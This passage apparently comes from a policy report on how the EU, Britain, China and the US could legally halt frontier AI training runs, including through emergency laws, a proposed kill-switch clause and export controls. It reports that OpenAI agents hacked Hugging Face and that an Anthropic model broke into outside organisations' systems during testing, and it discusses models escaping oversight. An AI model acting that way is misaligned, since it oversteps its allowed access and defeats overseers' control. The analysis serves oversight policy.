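The act leaves national security to the member states, so the French government would have to stop the run near Marseille. Its local representative, the prefect, can requisition goods, services and people by written order if a present or foreseeable threat to public safety requires it and the prefect's ordinary means are not enough. In October 2022 prefects used this power to send striking workers back to fuel depots. The prefect can also order "any useful measure" until the threat is over, which might include switching off a cluster. The order could take effect the same day. The company could ask an administrative judge to suspend it, and if a fundamental freedom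 was at stake, the judge would have 48 hours to rule. Nobody has tried this on a data centre, and the government would presumably have to explain to the judge why a model that has harmed no one is a threat to public safety.

Privacy regulators have come closer to stopping AI training than anyone else in Europe. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of the disputed data. Italy's regulator had ChatGPT withdrawn from the country for four weeks in 2023. A government that needed to act quickly might use privacy law as the Trump administration used export law in June. But a privacy regulator can only forbid the use of personal data, so a developer could continue a training run with other data, including text generated by older models.

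### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test case concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

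In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). About two months after sending those requests, the Commission had completed only the first step in the table. Nobody claims that these incidents still pose an immediate danger, so it would probably act faster in an emergency.

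Some lawyers doubt that the act applies at all, because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face's servers count as such conditions. The act's definition weakens that argument, because it describes such testing as something a developer does outside the laboratory to gather data about a system, and neither company intended to test its model on other people's computers.

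The Commission would do better to ask whether each model was already on the market, because the exemption covers work on a model before its release. The exact dates could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June. If a model was on sale in the EU when it escaped, its developer already had a duty to reduce the risks of developing it. Stanciuc also reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

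Opening an investigation would not stop any work at either company. The Commission could accept binding promises, such as better-isolated test environments, and close the case. It will most likely do so, because it has reasons to be cautious. When it fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law in September 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs. European companies also want access to the newest models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

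### Britain's emergency laws

British ministers have a much broader emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they could use, at least in theory, to stop the run in Slough within hours.

The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and the disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The event can take place abroad. It must have happened, be happening or be "about to occur", and new rules must be urgently needed because existing laws would be too slow or too weak.

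If ministers are satisfied of all this, the King makes emergency regulations on their advice. A senior minister can make them alone if arranging a royal order would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including banning particular activities and letting officials requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation. They have to be proportionate, and they can't amend the Human Rights Act or set prison terms longer than three months. A three-month term might not deter a company close to a breakthrough, but the regulations could also let the police enter its premises and shut down its machines.

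The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and if Parliament is not sitting, ministers generally have to recall it. Even if approved, the regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Judges can strike them down from the first day.

Nobody has ever used these powers. In 2020 ministers told MPs that they were not using them against the coronavirus because they had known about the virus too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the act. If the government has time to pass a new law, it is hard to show that it urgently needs to act without one. A model that was disabling hospitals would clearly qualify, but an acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic probably would not. A danger that officials had watched grow for months would raise the same objection as the virus did.

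A new law may therefore be the more realistic way to stop a training run, and Britain can pass one quickly. The Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to royal assent. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament returned from recess and in one day passed a law that let ministers take control of the Chinese-owned steelworks in Scunthorpe. The owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces, and the law let officials order it to keep them running and enter the site by force if it refused. The same method would work for halting a training run, provided the government had a majority and could explain the danger to MPs before the run finished.

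The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has limited relevance because its powers apply to deals. Ministers can examine and block deals that give someone control of a company or of valuable assets, including software and designs. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of many deals in advance. Ministers can freeze a deal with an interim order while they review it. The initial review normally takes 30 working days, and further review can take another 75. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

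The act doesn't apply to a developer that trains a model in its own data centre, because the developer acquires nothing. If someone were buying the developer, ministers could attach conditions to the sale, which might include a right to pause training. They can't use the act on Google's purchase of DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI company, because that deal took place in 2014 and the act covers only deals from November 2020 onwards.

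### The British kill-switch amendment

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to create a power specifically for AI by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This government bill, then before Parliament, was meant to update the rules for companies that provide essential services, including data centres. According to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, the group helped Sobel propose "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the amendment.

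The full text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), is more practical than most American proposals. Ministers would have had to make detailed regulations before anyone could use the power. The regulations would have required operators of data centres used for AI to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
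- maintain a secure line to the minister responsible
- hold regular emergency drills
- investigate what went wrong, and fix it, before starting up again.

Breaking these rules would have been a crime. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was about to break them, the regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel those measures or order compensation. This right did not cover the original shutdown order, for which the clause required only a report to Parliament within seven days and a debate in each House. An operator could still have asked a court to review that order under ordinary public law. The clause set no time limit on a shutdown.

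The trigger required that an important computer system had already been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. An AI system counted as "used or deployed" if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services.

An unreleased model in Slough would not meet that definition, because only its developer had access to it. The minister could not have used the clause against it even if it broke into the electricity grid during training. But once a public model had caused an emergency, the minister could have closed the whole data centre, which would have stopped any training run there. The clause's rules on equipment and drills covered training sites, but an emergency caused by a model in training did not trigger the minister's powers. This looks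 like a drafting mistake, since the clause also required regular reports on "superintelligent AI" that could escape human oversight, and such an AI might well escape before its release.

Sobel spoke for the clause when the Commons debated the bill on June 16, arguing that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs did not add the clause to the bill. The government defeated another amendment that day, on reducing dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

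Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then took up the idea in the House of Lords. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligence built in the United States.

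This is a strong objection to cutting off British users, but Sobel's clause would also have let ministers stop machines inside Britain. If an agent were attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, switching it off would help even if AI development continued abroad. The objection is stronger for frontier training, because very little of it happens in Britain. The publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,400 advanced chips. At the speed per chip assumed for the Texas cluster, a run of 10^26 operations would take it roughly a year and a half.

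### What the British government wanted instead

Ministers had been more open to restrictions than that reply suggests. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on September 4 that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In August they had also added a power of their own that would let a minister order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable equipment they already had. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, the government would publicly name the company receiving the order but not the supplier, and could bar the company from discussing the order.

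With that power, a minister could stop a hospital or a power company from using a particular model. The power is poorly suited to stopping a training run, because a developer that rents space in a data centre is the operator's customer, not its supplier. The bill also lets ministers give other national security directions to the companies it regulates. Such a direction might require an operator to disconnect machines that threatened essential networks, although ministers would need some evidence of the threat.

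Parliament might not see every direction. In February, a minister told an MP that Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions. A few days later, the minister wrote that the government would normally lay copies before Parliament but might use other forms of scrutiny if national security required it (committee record, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

On October 19 the government proposed another clause, this one about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and an industry consultation to follow. Smith reads it as a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. On that reading, a developer could become a "critical supplier" simply because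 a British energy company uses its model. Neither description mentions stopping a training run.

The bill had nearly completed its passage through Parliament by late November. On November 24 the Commons considered the Lords amendments and rejected a Conservative-backed change to one of them by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Given majorities of that size, the kill switch had little chance of passing without the government's support.

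The bill had taken more than five years to develop, and a Lords committee still called the government "complacent" about hostile states (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). British ministers have shown that they can take over a steelworks in a day, but so far they have not seen a reason to prepare a similar power for AI. They would also worry about losing access to American models.

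### China's written powers

China has no single law on AI, but its officials have more legal ways to stop a data centre than European officials do. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. Once an emergency has begun, the government in charge of the response can close premises, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. In a public security emergency, it can also take control of the electricity supply in a particular area. Officials can requisition property too, but are supposed to return it and pay compensation.

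These powers would apply fairly well to a run in Inner Mongolia if the model had attacked something. County governments handle small emergencies and higher levels of government take over larger ones, so the order could come from the county, the region or Beijing. The law doesn't require officials to get a judge's permission first.

It is less clear whether the law would cover a model that was only improving very fast. Its definition of an emergency includes sudden events that "may cause" serious harm, but most of the harsh measures apply after the event has happened. Chinese officials, like British ministers, would find it hard to call a trend an event. They would probably worry about this less, because a Chinese company is very unlikely to persuade a court to overrule them.

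In February 2025, China's Communist Party leadership and central government also revised the national emergency plan and included AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. Such a plan sets out officials' responsibilities but doesn't itself give them new powers over companies.

China's legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. A new article provides for state support for AI research and computing infrastructure, along with better risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight, but it contains no power to stop a training run. An older article, which may be more useful in a crisis, lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public security. Before the law existed, the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after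 riots in 2009. As in the United States, though, cutting a data centre's connections would not stop a training run inside one building.

Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are shorter than California's 15 days, but a company can only report an incident once it has recognised it.

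Since August 2023, China's rules for AI models themselves have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can delay a release by not completing the registration, and it can order a company to suspend a service. But the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the regulator formally has no more control over an unreleased research model than the European Commission has.

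### How China has stopped companies

In practice, Chinese officials rarely start from the exact wording of a rule. The internet regulator is also the office of a party commission led by President Xi Jinping, so a request from it carries the party's authority. Large companies have party committees, and since 2021 a state fund has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. If officials wanted to stop a training run quickly, they would most likely summon the company's executives and tell them to stop it, and could provide the formal legal basis later.

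China's campaign against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 shows how quickly its government can act. On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The following summer, the internet regulator stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users two days after its shares began trading in New York. Two days later, the regulator had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores.

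Neither company took the government to court. When Alibaba itself was fined 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, it said it sincerely accepted the penalty. An American company would probably have quickly challenged such a fine in court.

However, neither company had to shut down. Didi's existing customers could still order cars, and Ant continued to process payments. The officials were also worried about financial risk, data and the power of the companies' founders. They did not have to judge whether a technology was dangerous or check what a computer was doing in either case.

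China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison with a halt on AI training, because both activities use warehouses full of specialised computers that need a great deal of electricity. On May 21 a committee of the State Council announced a crackdown. Local governments carried it out within weeks, partly by having power companies cut the mines off. Sichuan province told its power companies to disconnect 26 suspected mining projects by June 20. According to researchers at the University of Cambridge, China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from over 40% in the spring to zero in July.

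By September the share was back above 20%. The researchers estimated these shares from miners' internet addresses, and suspected that many miners had never stopped but had hidden their location until the worst of the crackdown was over. So the Chinese state closed nearly every large site in about two months, but many small ones escaped. A crackdown on AI would probably follow the same pattern, because a state-owned electricity company could hardly overlook a frontier training run but could easily miss small experiments.

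The campaigns were expensive. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during 2021, and Didi could not register new users again until January 2023. In July 2021 the government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people. By March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He was trying to calm investors by promising that the campaign against the large platforms would end soon. Chinese officials would remember these losses if asked to stop the country's leading AI developer.

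They would also need to hear about the danger in time, and the Chinese system is not good at passing bad news upwards. In January 2020 the authorities closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with eight hours' notice, but in the weeks before, local officials had played down the outbreak and police had reprimanded doctors who warned about it. An engineer in Inner Mongolia who noticed a prestigious national project behaving strangely might also be reluctant to report it.

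Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought risks the country had never faced before, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Four months later the government published a plan to put AI into almost every part of the economy, with a target of over 70% use of AI agents and similar tools in key sectors by 2027. The two policies would conflict if a warning concerned a model the economy depended on. Chinese leaders would probably stop a model quickly if it threatened public order or the Communist Party's control. They would be much slower to stop one whose main fault was that it was improving too fast, especially if they believed American companies were still training theirs.

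## Projects that span borders or move their computers

A frontier project can have its headquarters in San Francisco, its engineers in London and its chips in Abu Dhabi. A government that wants to stop such a project may control only part of it.

### What a state can reach

A government can act on the company and its people, on hardware in its territory, and on goods and technology whose export it controls.

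A state can tell its own citizens and companies what to do anywhere in the world, and punish them by taking property they still have at home. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored a summons to testify at a corruption trial in Washington. The court fined him $60,000 and took the money from his American property, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1932.

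Police can enter a data centre in their own country, whoever owns the chips, but they need the host government's permission to enter one abroad. Export controls give a government some power over chips abroad, because it can attach conditions before the chips leave and later punish a buyer who breaks them, if only by refusing to sell more.

A law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to people, companies or equipment outside the territory of the state that made it. Congress can pass such laws, but American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless its text clearly shows that Congress intended otherwise. A halt law that didn't mention work in other countries would give a company a good reason to move its training abroad.

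### Where the chips are and who owns them

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for the rest of the world.

Ownership is about as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). They also own data centres abroad, so an American order to them would affect some foreign sites.

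The companies that train frontier models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a computer's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can reach many AI supercomputers remotely.

### Rules that follow a chip abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and many of those chips never pass through the United States. Washington controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain items made abroad. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product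 (FDP) Rules* also requires that the item be going to a particular destination, user or use. A typical case is a Taiwanese chip made with American design software and bound for China.

The Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Officials can extend the rule quickly. They announced a version for Russia less than 24 hours after its forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

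But the rule mainly controls shipments, and it gives officials no general power to switch off a chip that has arrived lawfully. An export licence can also restrict what the buyer does with the chip. In January 2026 the department began considering sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case (Federal Register (2026)). Under the conditions listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, buyers must screen remote users, and if they rent the chips out, model weights trained on them may not go to undisclosed users or leave without the department's authorisation.

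A similar condition could require a foreign data centre to stop a job at Washington's request. Nobody outside the deals knows whether any Gulf licence contains such a condition. When the department approved chips for G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, in November 2025, it mentioned only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish those requirements.

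The United States has since relaxed its export controls. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from July, lets the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a licence. This removes the document in which American officials usually set conditions. They keep some influence over future deliveries because the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. The two can avoid reapplying by becoming American companies, which would also make it easier for American officials to give them orders.

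In November, congressional negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill. The Act would require a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted an exported chip to a forbidden country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the department could choose a method other than inspections, and that any inspections would be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. The mechanism would help officials find a relocated cluster but would not stop it from running.

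### A training run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the company from the Texas example trains its model in Abu Dhabi instead. A local partner owns the building and the chips, and engineers in London manage the run. This resembles Stargate UAE, where G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI expected the site's first 200 megawatts, with about 253,000 H100-equivalents, by December 2026. At the efficiency assumed for the Texas cluster, that much capacity could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 11 days.

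If Congress has also passed a halt law that covers work abroad, and the Commerce Department serves an order at the company's San Francisco headquarters, the managers there have to cancel the job, even though the machines are 13,000 kilometres away in the UAE. The UAE doesn't need to consent, because the company is only instructing its own staff and closing its own account.

Even without a new law, the president would have a better case under IEEPA here than in Texas, because a foreign company owns the chips. The president could try to forbid the American company from renting them, though the declared threat would still have to come substantially from abroad.

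The London engineers work for a British subsidiary. American officials can't search their office or arrest them, but headquarters can withdraw their access to the cluster. American officials have more power over any American citizens among them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips, and several equipment suppliers pulled their American staff out within days.

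The British government could object. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid British businesses to obey foreign measures that threaten the country's trading interests. They used it in 1982, when President Reagan tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline by banning foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment. Britain ordered four companies to ignore the ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser's American managers cut the subsidiary off from a company computer in Pittsburgh, but the finished compressors sailed anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. Losing remote access would disrupt an AI project much more than it disrupted the delivery of compressors that were already built.

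The American order does not bind the partner in Abu Dhabi, at least when it uses its own machines on its own soil. If the partner has a copy of the weights and can decrypt them, it could continue the job after the company cancels it. Washington could put pressure on the partner by threatening to stop selling it chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). The report also says that G42's controlling figure is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president. In a case like this, getting the partner's consent would be almost the same as getting the host state's.

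The site might also have an American operator. Lutnick said in 2025 that only data centres managed by approved American operators would be eligible to run the chips then going to the UAE (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). The Commerce Department could serve an order on such an operator at its American headquarters, as it could with the owner of a rented data centre in Tennessee.

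| Party | What the United States can do alone | What needs another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| The company in San Francisco | Order it to cancel the job, withdraw access and secure its copies of the weights | Nothing, unless a foreign law forbids the company to comply |
| The engineers in London | Make headquarters withdraw their access; give orders to American citizens | Searching the office or arresting anyone (UK) |
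| The partner in Abu Dhabi | Stop sales of new chips and perhaps repairs and software updates | Compelling it to disconnect machines or hand over storage (UAE) |
| The data centre | Very little, unless an American company operates it | Inspecting it, seizing equipment or cutting the power (UAE) |

If the UAE refused, the United States could use only pressure or force. Force can stop a data centre. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread their planned AI campus across the country and are considering putting some of it underground. This would protect the computers from missiles, but inspectors admitted by the UAE would have more sites to check.

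### Copying the weights before the order arrives

A developer that serves customers on several continents probably keeps finished weights in several countries, so another copy abroad may not look suspicious. The 14-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example would take just over three hours to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Suppose the company sends it to a data centre abroad, rented from a provider with no American ties, the day before the order arrives.

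The order can still bind the company. American courts generally look at who controls data rather than where it is stored. Congress made this explicit for communications and cloud providers in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The act requires these providers to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. A halt law could similarly cover every copy the company controls. A company that wants to keep its American customers, bank accounts and staff would probably comply.

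It is less clear whether the copying itself was legal. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires permission to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are those trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers don't publish the weights. The rule covers some of these models even if they were trained abroad, on chips made with American technology (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). This extends the foreign direct product rule from chips to the models trained on them.

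The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that this policy could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the rule remains legally in force, but another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), notes that the GAO can't make anyone enforce it.

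The company in the example may not have broken even the unenforced rule, which exempts some exports by companies based in the United States or allied countries. A checkpoint from early in the run could also fall below the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could send an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any further transfer, but the company could still use the weights where they were.

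If the people holding the copy have broken with the company, the US government could freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. Prosecutors could charge them but would need the host country to arrest them. Britain, for instance, generally extradites people only for conduct that would also be a crime under British law, and disobeying an American halt order is not. The quickest remedy would be for the host government to seize the servers, but it would have to agree to do so.

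### How quickly a project could move

Although the files can be moved in hours, building a data center to use them takes years. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to take about eighteen months. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, buildings have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

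Moving the chips would hardly be quicker. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's recent chips fill roughly 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. Customs officers would have a good chance of noticing a shipment that size, and the new site would need suitable power and cooling.

A company in a hurry would therefore have to rent existing capacity. That is difficult for a large training run because American companies own most AI chips, including many outside the United States, and an order could forbid them to host it. The remaining providers would have to move existing customers off tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

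Moving the researchers matters less than it used to, because they can control a cluster from another continent and AI agents already do some of their work. A few dozen people with a copy of the weights and a thousand rented chips could resume small experiments within days, so the order would not have stopped the research entirely.

A company that expected a halt order could prepare a foreign site a year or two ahead. It could do this openly, since American policy encourages AI companies to build in the Gulf.

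### Foreign developers and published weights

The United States can do little to stop a Chinese developer that uses Chinese chips. It can't serve an order on the managers or cut off the power, so the Chinese government would have to use its own emergency powers to stop the project.

American officials can limit how many chips such a developer gets. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much as Nvidia (Epoch AI).

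A developer with fewer chips could still complete a frontier training run. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If its chips ran as efficiently as those in the Texas cluster, they could complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold on domestic chips, though it would have much less computing power left for experiments and serving customers.

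Many Chinese developers also use American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Washington has more influence over Chinese companies' data centres abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirms that companies based in China need a licence for advanced chips even if they install them elsewhere. It lets legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they have "until further notice", which suggests American officials think they could require some operators to stop.

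No single government can recall model weights once they are published. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw it, the company could close its own service, but every downloaded copy would still work. American officials could order cloud companies not to host the model, but this would inconvenience ordinary users more than anyone with their own chips.

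As a precaution, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before release, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But anyone with the weights and suitable data can train the model further to try to restore the lost skills.

### Whether a halt only shifts the lead

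Opponents of a unilateral halt argue that it would give the lead to whoever kept going. Suppose the United States stopped all its frontier developers for 135 days, the longest the FRONTIER Act would allow before the department needed a new finding. If Chinese developers started three months behind and kept their pace, they would catch up after about 90 days and be about six weeks ahead when the halt ended. The halt would not have made their models any safer.

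That calculation probably overstates the loss. It compares public models, and American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. They also have far more chips, which would help them catch up after a halt. Chinese developers might slow down too. Anthropic says some of them train on its models' answers, and a halt that included deployment would cut off their supply of new answers. But a long halt, or repeated halts, would eventually use up these advantages.

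Supporters reply that a halt can give governments time to reach an agreement, and that a government can make its halt conditional on others joining. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a similar halt in August 1985, stopping all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

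Kennedy's offer came after years of negotiation, when both sides already wanted a treaty and could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. The Reagan administration, by contrast, thought it needed more tests and doubted it could verify a complete ban. A halt on AI would therefore have a better chance of leading to an agreement if diplomats had worked out the terms beforehand. The United States could offer China access to chips in return, though China could use the same chips to speed up its AI development if the agreement collapsed.

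Each side could partly check the other's compliance without inspectors. Epoch AI worked out from satellite images that buildings at Horinger were running, partly by looking for moving fans on the cooling towers. But neither satellite images nor power readings can show whether computers are being used for training or inference, so a deal that stopped only training would need inspectors inside the buildings or monitoring equipment that both governments trusted.

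## Abuse of halt powers and the safeguards proposed

Officials who can stop a dangerous AI project can also stop a harmless one. They could use this power to punish a company they dislike, help a competitor, get control of a model, or keep an industry under emergency rules after the danger has passed. They could also fail to use it when they should. Halt powers written for AI, such as the European Commission's power to have a model taken off the EU market, still have little record of use, so most of the evidence comes from other laws and other kinds of emergency.

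### Punishing a company or helping its rival

The best evidence of punishment is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a federal judge in California found to be retaliation for the company's criticism, though an appeals court in Washington upheld a similar measure under another law. The evidence about the June export order is weaker. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out because of the earlier dispute. It suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models might face the same restrictions. Two weeks after the order, the government had OpenAI limit a launch, which counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic was singled out. But outsiders can't tell while the government keeps its reasons secret. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill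 Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view of the episode, which is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it.

Nobody has shown that officials restricted one AI company to help another, but an order against a single developer helps its rivals whatever the motive. If two American developers were level and the government stopped one for 135 days, the other could keep improving at the doubled pace METR measured at Anthropic. In that time it would make as much progress as it would have made in about nine months at the old pace.

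There is evidence of favouritism in disaster relief. *Government's response to Hurricane Katrina* (Sobel and Leeson, 2006) includes the use of disaster declarations and aid to win votes among its explanations for the federal government's failures. Earlier research by Thomas Garrett and Sobel found that presidents declared more disasters in states that mattered to their re-election. A president with friends at one AI company, or a government that owned shares in it, would face a similar temptation to favour that company when using halt powers.

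### Controlling the models, or waiting too long

Officials can gain a lot of control over a model without owning it, because a ban with exceptions lets them choose who can use it. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department was approving the list of organisations that could use Mythos. There is no sign that anyone issued the order to gain this control.

Leicht's *Locked Down* gives a plausible reason to expect such controls to grow. Once officials have dealt with one way a model might leak or be misused, they notice another. Customers might find a jailbreak or train a rival model on its answers, and spies might steal it from a poorly guarded data centre. The company can usually reply only that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence official. This is a prediction about incentives, though the NSA's plans for cryptography research fit it quite well.

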